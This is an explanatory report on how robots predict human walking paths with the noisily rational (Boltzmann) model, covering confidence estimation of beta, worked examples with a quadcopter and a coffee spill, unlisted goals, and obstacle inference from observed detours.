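# When robots misjudge what people are trying to do: failures of the approximately rational model of human behaviour

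## How a robot predicts where a person will go

Human motion prediction means estimating where a person will be over the next few seconds from what a robot can currently observe of her and her surroundings. Drones, delivery robots, robot arms and self-driving cars all need it when they share space with people. Many of them predict a person's path by assuming that she has chosen one of a set of goals known to the robot and will mostly take an efficient route to it. These predictions go wrong when she steps around a hazard missing from the robot's map, heads for a place missing from its list of goals, changes her mind on the way, or cares about something the robot cannot represent.

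*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, separates planners that react only to current sensor readings from planners that first predict where moving obstacles will go. Reactive planning is fast but lacks foresight, which is a serious handicap for a slow robot. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter that flew at no more than 0.25 m/s in any one direction, in a room where a person walked at about 1 m/s. The quadcopter could move at most 25 cm in any one direction while the person walked a metre, so it had to start moving early, and for that it needed some idea of where she was going. But prediction also adds a new way to fail, because a robot that relies on a wrong forecast will steer into space it expects to stay empty.

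### Extrapolating, learning, and reasoning from goals

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts the methods into three families. Physics-based methods extrapolate from the person's current motion. The simplest assumes that she will keep her present speed and heading, which is often accurate enough for a second or two on open floor. Over longer periods it predicts paths that run into walls, because its equations don't account for where she might want to go.

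Pattern-based methods learn from recordings of how people have moved, now usually with a neural network. They can handle busy places where movement is too complex to model by hand, but they need a lot of data from similar places, and what they learn in an office may no longer apply after the furniture is moved.

This report concerns the planning-based family of methods, in which the robot models the person as planning a route. It takes a map and a goal set, which is a list of her possible goals, and works out how she would get to each. Rudenko and colleagues judge that these methods tend to predict further ahead than extrapolation and transfer to new places better than learned patterns, provided that designers can state the goals explicitly and supply a map. They add that researchers had run too few comparisons across the families to settle which performs best, so their judgement rests more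 on how the methods work than on measured results.

Deep learning has since come to dominate the benchmarks, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey that sorts methods into the same three families. But most of that progress has been in driving, where roads are alike and public datasets are large. Homes, offices and factories vary in layout, objects and habits, and data from them costs more to collect and is harder to reuse. Many current systems mix the families, for instance by using a network to propose goals and a planner to work out the routes.

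### From choice theory to robots

The formula at the centre of goal-based prediction began as a theory of how people choose among separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to econometrics and mathematical psychology, particularly Luce's axiom of choice. Under Luce's rule, the probability that someone picks an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the result is the Luce–Shepard rule. Roboticists apply the same rule to movements and call it the Boltzmann model or the noisily rational model. Under this model, a person is more likely to take an action the better it serves her assumed goal.

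Cognitive scientists have used the same model to study how people infer purposes from what they see others do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled an agent in a small maze that could stay put or move in any of eight directions. Every move carried a penalty until the agent reached its goal, and the agent picked the best move only with some probability. Inverse planning means running this model backwards, from the moves to the goal that would explain them. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through such mazes, and their judgements about the figures' goals and next moves agreed well with the model. These results support the idea that observers interpret movement as roughly efficient pursuit of a goal, but they don't show how closely people crossing a real room fit that description.

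In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to learn people's preferences from noisy recordings of real driving, and used them to infer a driver's destination and route from the first part of a trip. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied the approach to people on foot, so that a robot could weigh its own travel time against the disruption it caused them.

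### The formula

In the form that Fisac and colleagues use, the model assigns a probability to each action a person could take next:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β·Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′; g))

Here x is her state, which for a walker can be just her position on the floor. The action u is what she does next, such as a step in some direction, and g is her goal. Q(x, u; g) is the value of taking action u in state x if she wants to reach g and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over every action u′ open to her and makes the probabilities add up to one, so the probability of an action is proportional to the numerator, exp(β Q).

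The remaining parameter, β, is a number from zero upwards that sets how closely the robot expects her to follow the model. At β = 0, every exponent is zero and every action is equally likely, so her goal has no effect on the forecast. When β is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the best action, or is shared among the best if several tie, and the robot expects her to take an optimal route. Researchers first interpreted β as a measure of the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues proposed interpreting it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and had the robot estimate it from her movements as she walked.

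The size of β means little without the units of Q. If Q is measured in metres, then at β = 10 an action that adds 10 cm to the person's route is about 2.7 times less likely than the best action. At β = 0.05, a 20 m detour produces the same factor.

### An illustration with eight directions

The numbers in this example are calculated from the formula rather than measured. A walker stands 10 m due west of her goal, about to take a 1 m step in one of the eight compass directions. Q is the negative of the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance then left to the goal, the same form that Fisac and colleagues use for their walking person. A step east leaves 9 m to go, so its Q is −10, while a step north leaves √101 m, or about 10.05 m, so its Q is about −11.05.

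| Step | Distance left (m) | Q | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 9.00 | −10.00 | 0.924 | 0.275 | 0.131 |
| North-east, south-east (each) | 9.32 | −10.32 | 0.038 | 0.199 | 0.129 |
| North, south (each) | 10.05 | −11.05 | 0.000025 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| North-west, south-west (each) | 10.73 | −11.73 | 0.00000003 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| West | 11.00 | −12.00 | 0.000000002 | 0.037 | 0.119 |

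At β = 10, the robot assigns nearly all the probability to a step east and a little to a slight veer to either side. At β = 0.05, it assigns almost equal probability to every direction, although east is still slightly more likely than the others.

To plan its own movements, the robot has to predict where she may be at each moment over the next several seconds, so it applies the formula repeatedly. It starts with all the probability on her present position. For the next moment, it divides that probability among the positions she could step to, in the proportions the formula gives. For each later moment, it does the same from every position she might have reached, adding the probabilities together when different paths lead to the same place. The result is a map for each future moment, with a probability for every spot on the floor.

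In the example, the chance that she is 2 m east of her start after two steps is 0.924 × 0.927, or about 0.86, at β = 10 and 0.017 at β = 0.05. The spot 2 m north of her start matters more for safety. The robot gives it a probability of about one in four billion at β = 10 and about 1.5% at β = 0.05. Fisac and colleagues had their drone accept only plans whose chance of collision stayed below 1%. A drone with that limit could fly through the northern spot at β = 10 but would have to avoid it at β = 0.05.

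So far the robot has known the person's goal. If its goal set contains several goals, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. It multiplies each goal's old probability by the probability of her latest step given that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot considers a door 10 m east and a desk 10 m north equally likely, and she steps east. At β = 10 that step has probability 0.924 if she wants the door and 0.000025 if she wants the desk, so the odds become about 36,000 to 1 for the door. At β = 0.05 the same step raises the door's probability only from 0.50 to about 0.51. To forecast her position, the robot computes a map for each goal and averages the maps, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

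### Little data, new rooms, and the value of a known goal

The model is appealing largely because designers have to supply so little. Given a floor plan, some plausible destinations and distance as the cost function, it can forecast where people will go before the robot has observed anyone. Where distance is too crude, designers can learn the cost function from recordings, as Ziebart and colleagues did for pedestrians. They based it on features of the surroundings instead of particular places, and they report that this lets predictions carry over to a rearranged or entirely different environment. However, according to Rudenko and colleagues, the running time of classical planning algorithms generally grows exponentially with the number of people, the size of the space and the length of the forecast.

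A Stanford study from September 2026, *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (Burns, Khanum and colleagues, 2026), measured how much knowing where someone is going helps to predict their path. It has been submitted for publication but not yet peer-reviewed. Nine participants wore glasses that recorded their movement, surroundings and gaze while they did small errands, such as opening a fridge or turning on a sink, in campus buildings they already knew. The researchers used just under four hours of recordings to train a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that generates possible paths. They scored its forecasts over the next five seconds by their average distance from the path the person took.

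Assuming constant velocity gave a median error of 0.77 m. The network reduced this to 0.45 m using motion, obstacles, labelled objects and gaze, to 0.32 m when the position of the goal was added, and to 0.26 m when a shortest path to the goal was added as well. No other added input helped as much as this information about intent. Knowing the goal cut the error from 0.51 m to 0.17 m when people slowed down, because the network could then predict where they would stop. It barely helped when they sped up (0.87 m to 0.83 m), because knowing where someone is going does not help predict when they will set off.

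These figures are closer to the best a robot could do than to what it would achieve in use. The researchers took each person's goal from the later part of the recording, so it was always correct, which no robot's guesses will be. Their predictor was also a learned network rather than the noisily rational model, so the result is evidence that knowing the goal helps prediction, but not that the formula is right. People strayed from the shortest path often enough that the researchers recomputed it every five seconds from the person's current position, which counts slightly against the simplest version of the formula.

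### When the model is misspecified

A model is misspecified when none of its settings describes what the person is doing. In the noisily rational model, each setting combines a goal from the goal set with a value of β, while the map and the definition of Q stay fixed. A misspecified model can still make a correct forecast sometimes.

Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically on the way to the same destination as before, and only this would be noise in the model's sense. She may have changed her mind. That is a goal switch, a change from one goal to another during the task, and a robot that assumes one fixed goal per trip cannot represent it. Or she may have finished an errand the onlooker knew nothing about, such as posting a letter, and be moving on to the next thing. This explanation involves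 an unlisted goal, one that is missing from the goal set.

Noise is the scatter that the model itself predicts. In the eight-direction example at β = 10, the walker veers north-east about once in 26 steps, so seeing her do so gives the robot little reason to doubt its model. But the model gives two steps due north in a row a probability of one in four billion. It is far more plausible that she is avoiding a hazard missing from the robot's map, or that she wants something else. The robot could lower β until those steps were no longer surprising, but it would then predict that she is almost as likely to go south or west next as north. That prediction would fairly reflect the robot's uncertainty, but it would describe her steady walk north poorly.

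*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) criticises models of goal inference that allow for error only as Boltzmann noise on individual actions, because mistakes can also be consistent. Someone who has formed a bad plan will carry it out purposefully, step by step, and random slips would not produce that pattern. Nor would they produce the effects of a consistent bias, for instance in how a driver weighs risk.

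Sometimes the form of the rule is at fault. Luce's rule treats every option as separate, so near-copies of one option draw probability away from the rest. Bobu and colleagues tested this online by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. A second group saw two more routes on the right, much like the first one there. The noisily rational model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. Changing β would not fix this, because the three routes on the right were equally good and the model counts each of them in full at any β. The test was small (37 people in the second group), and participants picked routes on a screen. But real floors do have lopsided choices like this, such as one narrow gap on the left and a wide space on the right with room for dozens of similar paths.

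Uncertainty among listed goals is a milder problem than misspecification, because one of the goals is right and a few more steps will usually show which. When the person's true goal is not on the list, more steps can make the robot's prediction worse. Suppose the door is to the east, the desk is to the north, β is still 10, and the walker steps south towards an unlisted goal. That step is very improbable under both listed goals, but more so under the desk, and Bayes' rule compares only those two. The odds become about 13,000 to 1 in favour of the door. A second step south raises them to nearly 70 million to 1, and the robot predicts with near certainty that she will turn east.

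## A walker who steps around a spill the robot cannot see

A coffee spill is enough to make the noisily rational model misspecified. In one of the trials that Fisac and colleagues ran for their 2018 study, people walking across a room to a goal on a small quadcopter's list had to step around spilled coffee that was not on the robot's map. Their routes were sensible given the spill, which they could see and the robot could not.

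The quadcopter had to reach its own target inside a box 3.66 m square and 2 m high. Its planner counted a collision whenever the quadcopter entered a square 0.3 m wide centred on the walker, at any altitude, so it could not avoid her by flying over her head. The planner also assumed that she would not react to the quadcopter, so the quadcopter had to keep a safe distance itself.

### Why a confident robot repeats its mistake

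Suppose the robot keeps β at 10 throughout. While she walks straight towards her goal, its forecasts are accurate, and it can plan to fly close beside her path. Then she reaches the coffee and turns aside. The robot measures her new position, but the model still gives more than 90% of the probability to a direct step, so it forecasts another nearly straight line from there. The same thing happens when she takes another step away from the line.

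The robot always uses her current position, but β is fixed, so her earlier steps have no effect on how it predicts the next one. She can depart from its predictions five times in a row, and it will make the sixth prediction with the same confidence.

The planner treats the floor beside her predicted line as almost certainly empty, even though she is walking into it. The forecast shows a conflict only when a straight line from her latest position to the goal crosses the quadcopter's path. By then there may be only a second or so left, which is very little time for such a slow quadcopter. In the simulated flights, the high-confidence robot held its course and came dangerously close to the walker.

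A quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 makes the opposite error. Its forecast spreads in all directions around her and covers much of the room within a few steps. The quadcopter then makes large detours to avoid places she has no reason to visit, even when she is walking in a straight line.

### Treating β as confidence

The spill shows why it makes sense for Fisac and colleagues to interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as the person's rationality. A walker who steps around spilled coffee is no less rational than one with a clear floor, but the robot's model describes her less well.

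The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed step, just as it would update a belief over goals:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β, g) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g) · b(β′)

Its forecast is also a weighted average of the maps for the different values of β. Using only a few values keeps the update fast enough to run while she walks.

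In the eight-direction example, suppose the robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05, and starts with even odds. A step straight towards the goal is about 7 times as likely at β = 10 as at β = 0.05, so three of them bring the odds to about 350 to 1 for β = 10. A step due north is about 4,900 times less likely at β = 10 than at β = 0.05, so one such step after those three changes the odds to about 14 to 1 for β = 0.05. A diagonal step is only 3.4 times less likely at β = 10.

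The table gives the probability of β = 10 after several sequences of steps. The values in the middle column are calculated as though she were still 10 m due west of her goal at every step. For the last column, her distance and direction from the goal are recalculated after each step.

| Steps observed | Geometry fixed | Geometry recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 east | 0.88 | 0.88 |
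| 3 east | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 3 east, then 1 north | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 east, then 1 north-east | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 east, then 2 north-east | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 3 east, then 3 north-east | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The robot detects a sharp turn immediately but is slow to detect a gentle detour. If the geometry is held fixed, the probability of β = 10 is still near 0.90 after three diagonal steps, which take the walker 2.1 m off her line. Recalculating the geometry helps, because each diagonal step leaves the goal further to her right and makes the next one harder to explain as movement toward it. But the robot still assigns a 90% probability to β = 10 after two diagonal steps, when she is 1.4 m off the line.

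This affects where the quadcopter will fly. Averaged over its belief, the chance that she will be 2 m due north of her current position in two steps is about 0.004% after three direct steps and 1.4% after the sideways step. A quadcopter with a 1% limit would therefore start to avoid that spot after the sideways step. After three diagonal steps with the geometry fixed, the chance is only about 0.16%, so the quadcopter would still fly there.

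The robot responds faster to a gentle detour when it has more than two values of β to choose from. Diagonal steps are too frequent for β = 10 and too purposeful for β = 0.05, but they fit β = 1 fairly well. Suppose the robot also considers β = 1 and starts with equal probabilities for all three values. After three direct steps followed by three diagonal ones, it assigns 78% to β = 1 and only 20% to β = 10, even with the geometry fixed.

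The method also has to let old evidence fade, or a long stretch of ordinary walking would make the robot very slow to update its belief. Ten direct steps would raise the odds for β = 10 to about 300 million to 1, and a sideways step would lower them only to about 60,000 to 1. Fisac and colleagues therefore even out the belief slightly between observations, so that recent steps count for more than older ones. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a variant in which the belief has a small probability of returning to its starting values at each step. With a 1% reset chance, the odds in the example level off at about 1,200 to 1 however long she walks straight, and one sideways step then cuts the probability of β = 10 to about 0.03.

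### From a forecast to a flight path

The planner has to allow for errors in the quadcopter's movements as well as in the forecast of the walker's. To find a path quickly, it plans as if the quadcopter could change velocity instantly. The real machine has to tilt before it can accelerate, and air currents push it around, so it always strays somewhat from the plan.

Fisac and colleagues dealt with this using FaSTrack, a planning framework that some of them had helped develop. FaSTrack calculates in advance the furthest the quadcopter can stray from any plan the planner might produce, as long as disturbances stay within a stated limit. For the quadcopter, this tracking-error bound is a box around the planned position, and the planner treats the quadcopter as if it filled the whole box.

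For each point on a possible path, the planner finds the rectangle of floor where the walker could collide with the quadcopter, given that the quadcopter may be anywhere in its box. It adds up the probability that the forecast assigns to that rectangle for the time when the quadcopter would reach the point. If the total is more than 1%, the planner rejects the point and every path through it. The researchers chose the 1% limit. They say a system's designers or operators have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a robot that avoided every place where the forecast gave the walker any probability of being might never be able to move.

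Checking single moments leaves out the risk that builds up along a path. The exact chance of a collision somewhere on the path takes too long to calculate in flight, because it depends on how her positions at different moments are related. Multiplying the chances as if the moments were independent is unrealistic, since a person who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. The researchers instead used the highest collision probability at any single moment as their estimate for the whole path.

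The true chance of a collision can't be lower than this estimate, but it can be much higher. Suppose a path has ten moments, each with a 0.9% chance of collision. If the same few possible walks cause the collisions at all ten moments, the chance of a collision on the path is 0.9%. If a different set of walks causes the collision at each moment, the chance is 9%. The planner scores the path at 0.9% in either case and accepts it.

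Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation "will err on the side of optimism", but argue that the robot keeps replanning and so can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises. That defence is reasonable when risk builds up slowly and the forecasts are roughly right, but less reassuring for a slow quadcopter whose forecasts may take two or three steps to reflect her turn.

### What the safety certificate is worth

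The researchers call the result a probabilistic safety certificate, and say in their introduction that the robot's paths will be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The certificate depends on a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its plan and on a prediction of where the walker will be. The bound is based on physics and doesn't depend on how people behave, but the prediction comes entirely from the noisily rational model. The researchers also say that any theoretical guarantee is tied to the model behind it.

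A forecast of 1% therefore depends on her moving as the model describes, which she doesn't do when she is about to step around a spill. Just before her first sideways step, she has been walking straight, so the robot's confidence is at its highest and the certificate allows paths through the floor she is about to enter. Estimating β can help only after she has done something unexpected. In a later journal article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, warn that when someone moves in a way the model gives too little probability, the robot may choose paths that only appear safe.

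Lowering β improves the forecast by making it wide enough to include what she does, but the percentages it gives to particular patches of floor still don't match how often people who meet a spill step there.

A robot could do without such percentages by staying out of every place she could physically reach. But within two seconds, a walker in the middle of the room could be almost anywhere in a box 3.66 m across, so the quadcopter would hardly be able to fly. The certificate is better understood as a limit on the risk the robot takes by its own estimate than as a measurement of how often it will hit someone. Measuring that would have required far more walks than the researchers recorded, since even 48 walks without a collision would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 6% per walk.

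### Sixteen walkers and a simulated quadcopter

The 48 recorded walks came from 16 people in three set-ups. In the first set-up, people walked straight to a known goal across a clear floor. The second was the same except for the spill. In the third, they visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not one of the known goals. A motion-capture system recorded their positions about 235 times a second.

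The researchers then replayed each walk in simulation while a quadcopter tried to cross the same space. They ran every walk with the β-estimating robot and with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10. All three used the same planner and tracking-error bound. For each run they recorded the smallest horizontal distance between the quadcopter and the walker, as a measure of safety, and the time the quadcopter took to reach its target.

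On the clear floor, the three robots performed about equally well. The robot that estimated β began uncertain but soon became confident because people walked directly, so estimating β did not worsen its performance. The low-confidence robot was about as fast as the others, although the researchers had expected it to be just as safe but slower.

With the spill, the β-estimating robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the walker. It also reached its target sooner than either of them, so keeping a safer distance did not slow it down. The high-confidence robot took a direct route but could lose time to a late correction, and the low-confidence robot kept making room for movements the walker never made. The β-estimating robot deviated slightly around the walker and carried on.

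The low-confidence robot came closer to people than the robot that estimated β, for less obvious reasons. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but the 1% limit may be part of the reason. Lowering β spreads probability over a larger area, so the share on any one patch can drop below the limit. In the eight-direction example at β = 0.05, the chance of three steps due north is about 0.2%. A planner with a 1% limit would accept a path through the spot where those steps lead, even though a walker going around an obstacle might well take them. If this is what happened, a vaguer forecast doesn't always make the robot more cautious, and the limit may need to change along with β.

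The comparison has several limitations. The robot was simulated and the walkers were recorded beforehand, so they could not react to it and the close approaches put nobody in danger. People near a real quadcopter might step back, which would make things safer, or turn to look at it, which would be another movement its model could not account for. Motion capture also gave the robot a far better view of the walker than a robot in a home or office would usually have.

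The researchers chose two baselines with β fixed at opposite ends of the range to show typical ways of failing. Estimating β beat both, but a robot with β fixed at 1 might have done so too. The trial therefore doesn't show that estimating β would beat a well-chosen constant.

The team also flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a person in a real room. This showed that the method could run on a physical robot, but all the comparisons above come from the simulation.

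Later work has made the method much faster. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, point out that earlier demonstrations involved at most two people, and that the robots had to move slowly because their forecasts took a long time to compute. The earlier programs worked through every position a person might occupy, whereas the new one follows many simulated walkers in parallel on a graphics processor. For each walker, the program draws a goal and a value of β from the robot's current belief, then simulates random steps with the probabilities that the noisily rational model gives. It produces the forecast by counting how many walkers end up in each part of the floor.

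This runs 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than equivalent programs on an ordinary processor, and Lu and colleagues used it to steer a real robot among several people with different goals. One of their example planners heavily penalises a path if its collision probability reaches 10% at any moment, ten times the limit used in 2018. Their work removes most of the computing delay, but not the delay in noticing a gentle detour, which arises because a slight veer is weak and ambiguous evidence.

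### Putting the spill on the map

The robot can infer from a falling β that its model predicts the walker poorly, but not why. It could instead keep assuming that she walks efficiently and work out what obstacle would make her route the efficient one.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to locate an obstacle on the floor from recordings of 16 volunteers walking around it. They divided the floor into squares one foot across and used walks over the empty floor to learn how people normally cross it, which gave them a probability for every possible route. Then they looked for squares that many of the expected routes crossed but none of the walks around the obstacle did.

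Ruling out a square removes every route through it, so each remaining route becomes more likely. Suppose 40% of expected routes cross a square. Ruling it out makes every other route 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as likely. One person avoiding the square is therefore weak evidence that something is there, but if 16 people avoid it, their walks taken together become about 3,500 times as likely. If only 1% of expected routes cross the square, the same 16 walks become just 1.17 times as likely, so the robot learns almost nothing about it.

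Among the squares that no one was observed crossing, the program rules out the one the model thought people were most likely to cross. It then recalculates the probabilities and repeats until ruling out another square would barely improve the fit. On the volunteers' walks, it found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but those were enough to make the rest unlikely places to walk. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A stricter stopping rule would have produced fewer of these false obstacles, and a looser one would have marked more of the real obstacle.

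The program can rule out a square only if no observed walk crosses it. This requirement suits walls better than spilled coffee, because a single person who steps in the spill, or strides over it with a foot landing in the wrong square, would stop the program from marking that square. Scobee and Sastry say they hope to relax this rule.

The robot also needs to know what people want before it can tell what they are avoiding. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of preferences and obstacles can produce the same behaviour. A walker who keeps to the left might be avoiding something on the right or might just like the left. These methods generally assume that the preferences are known and attribute any behaviour they don't explain to obstacles. Recordings of people walking before the spill can supply the preferences, but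 a robot entering an unfamiliar room won't have such recordings.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such methods recover the set of positions and speeds from which the person could no longer avoid the obstacle, which can be larger than the obstacle itself. This set is hardly larger than the spill for someone on foot, who can stop within a step. For a fast car, it would include a stretch of road in front of the hazard, so a slower vehicle that learned from the car would avoid road it could safely use.

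Newer methods are designed to need fewer observations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that requests demonstrations between the starting points and goals expected to reveal the most about an unknown obstacle. In simulations and on hardware, this located obstacles more accurately than requesting random demonstrations. The method suits a robot arm in training, but a delivery robot can't ask passers-by to walk particular routes around spilled coffee.

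One observation can be enough to locate an obstacle under strict conditions, according to *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Claire Tomlin co-wrote the study and also worked on the 2018 experiment. It considers teams of robots in which only some members know about an obstacle. Each robot first chooses the action it would take on open ground, and a safety filter then changes that action by the smallest amount needed to keep clear of obstacles. In the simplest case, the change points directly away from the obstacle, and an observer can work out the distance to it from the filter's limit on how quickly the robot may approach. If the obstacle is circular and its size is known, only one position is consistent with the change.

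Nguyen and colleagues tested this in simulation and with four-legged robots, where the observer could know both the original action and the corrected one. A robot watching a person sees only the step she takes, so it would have to guess the step she would have taken without the spill. The obvious tool for that is the noisily rational model. People also don't make the smallest possible correction. Some walk well clear of a puddle and others hop over its edge.

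### Hazards that other people can see

Researchers on self-driving cars have worked on a related problem under the name "people as sensors". Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, consider a car whose view of a crossing is blocked by the car in front. If the driver in front brakes, she may have seen a pedestrian who is hidden from the car behind. Five people each drove for about an hour in a simulator, making 1,440 approaches to a crossing in total. In half of them, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop. The researchers sorted the drivers' speed and acceleration over half a second into ten typical patterns and estimated how often each pattern occurred when a given patch of road was occupied. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that someone was there, given an observed pattern.

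This gave more accurate maps than sensors alone, but the same action can have different causes. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, note that a driver may slow down for a pedestrian, for a queue of traffic, or because she has spotted a parking space. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) allows for this by generating several plausible maps of the hidden area and combining evidence from several drivers. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) applies the idea to a small indoor wheeled robot, which estimates where hidden pedestrians are from how the visible ones move.

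Current systems learn these connections from large collections of traffic recordings. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to correct a fault in an earlier network, which tended to predict several neighbouring cars where only one was hidden, so the planner had to avoid many vehicles that did not exist. Their training method matches each real road user to exactly one prediction. They report fewer duplicates and more accurate predicted paths.

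Most of this research looks for objects hidden behind other objects. The coffee was in plain view, but the robot did not recognise it as something a person would avoid, and a method built for hidden objects can miss such a hazard. *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors* (Ranaraja, 2024), a single-author preprint, treats a pedestrian's sudden turn as a sign of an obstacle ahead or to one side. Because people also turn when they change their plans, the program checks each suspected obstacle against a laser scanner and deletes most of those in areas the scanner shows to be clear. A laser passing above a flat spill would not detect it, so the program would probably delete the spill as a false alarm.

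### Which remedy needs what

To estimate β, the robot needs only a goal, a measure of route length and a short list of possible values. It can react to a single sharp turn without knowing what caused it. In a plain-language account of the method, Fisac and colleagues give the example of a bee flying into the room. A map of the floor wouldn't explain why a person dodges the bee, but a robot that loses confidence in its forecast will still give her more space.

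The drawback is that the robot learns nothing lasting about the room. Once she is past the coffee and walking straight again, its confidence recovers. It will fail to predict the next person's detour around the same spot, no matter how many people have already made it.

Mapping the spill would fix this, since one obstacle on the map improves the forecast for everyone who comes later, until someone cleans up the spill. But the robot needs much more at the outset: a good account of how people walk when nothing is in the way, and either several observed walks past the same spot or firm assumptions about the obstacle's shape and how people avoid it. It also has to assume that something at a fixed place caused the detour.

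Mistakes also have different consequences. If a robot lowers β without good reason, it usually loses some time. If a car wrongly infers that a pedestrian is behind a van, it slows down unnecessarily. But if a robot adds a false obstacle to the map it uses to predict people, it will expect them to stay off a patch of floor they are free to cross. A quadcopter doesn't need to avoid a puddle itself, so it may choose that patch as a safe place to fly. Its predictions would then be as overconfident as those of the robot with β fixed at 10.

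This suggests that the robot could lower β as soon as one walker does something odd, but add an obstacle to the map only after several people have avoided the same place. None of the studies above tests that combination. Waiting would also help the robot distinguish someone veering around spilled coffee from someone heading for a door it has not listed. Neither method can do this from the first few steps, which may be the same in both cases.

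## A walker who heads for a destination the robot has not listed

A robot's list of goals can have gaps, just as its map can. In the third set-up of their 2018 study, Fisac and colleagues had people walk in a triangle, first to two goals on the quadcopter's list and then back to their starting point, which was not on it. A bystander would have easily understood the last leg, but it appeared irrational under the robot's model because it led to neither listed goal.

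Gaps like this are hard to avoid. The list contains places people often visit, and Fisac and colleagues think a robot is unlikely to know all of a person's goals even when its map is accurate. Some walks have no destination that anyone could list, such as when someone paces while on the phone or looks for a misplaced object.

### A belief that has to add up to one

If the robot assigns probabilities only to the listed goals, it cannot represent the possibility that the walker is heading somewhere else. Those probabilities always sum to one, so when one goal loses probability, at least one other must gain it.

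The following numbers are illustrative, calculated from the formula with the same eight possible 1 m steps as before. The robot lists two goals, one 10 m east of a walker and the other 10 m north, and assigns them equal probability. She wants neither and takes four steps south-east. The calculation gives each step the probability it would have at her starting point.

With β fixed at 10, the robot makes the same mistake as it did with the door and the desk. A south-east step has a probability of 0.038 if she wants the eastern goal and about 0.00000003 if she wants the northern one. After four steps, the robot is almost certain that she is going east and gives the northern goal a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. It also gives a 92% probability that her next step will be due east, although she has not yet taken a step in that direction.

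The robot's calculation does contain a sign that the walker may be heading for neither of the listed goals. Averaged over the two goals, four steps south-east have a probability of about one in a million at β = 10, while four steps east have a probability of more than one in three. This average is the denominator in Bayes' rule, but the robot uses it only to make the new probabilities sum to one.

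A designer could try adding "somewhere else" to the list of goals. But Bayes' rule needs a probability for each step under every hypothesis, so the designer would also have to specify how a person walks when the robot doesn't know their destination. One crude option is a low β, which treats the person as about equally likely to step in any direction.

### Estimating the goal and β together

Fisac and colleagues therefore have the robot keep one belief over every combination of goal and β. After each step, it updates them all together:

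new b(β, g) = P(u | x; β, g) · b(β, g) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g′) · b(β′, g′)

The sum is over every pair of β′ and g′. In the example, β is either 10 or 0.05 and there are two goals, so there are four pairs, each with a starting probability of 25%. The table shows the probability of the eastern goal, summed over both values of β, and the probability that β = 10, summed over both goals.

| Steps south-east | Eastern goal | β = 10 |
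|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 0.41% |

The robot can now use the evidence it previously discarded to estimate β. Four south-east steps are about 240 times more likely at β = 0.05 than at β = 10, so the robot shifts nearly all the probability to the lower value. It still considers the eastern goal slightly more likely, at 57%, because even at β = 0.05 a south-east step is about 7% more likely for someone going east than for someone going north. This preference rests on little evidence, but it does no harm because the two goals lead to almost the same forecast at this β.

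The change affects where the quadcopter will fly. With β fixed at 10, the predicted probability that the walker will be 2 m further south-east two steps from now is 0.14%, so a planner with a 1% limit would accept a path through there. With the joint belief, the probability is 1.6%, so the planner would avoid that spot.

Her four steps south-east have lowered the robot's confidence in its model, but it still hasn't inferred that she is heading that way. It gives a fifth step south-east a probability of 12.5%, slightly less than the 13.2% it gives a step due east.

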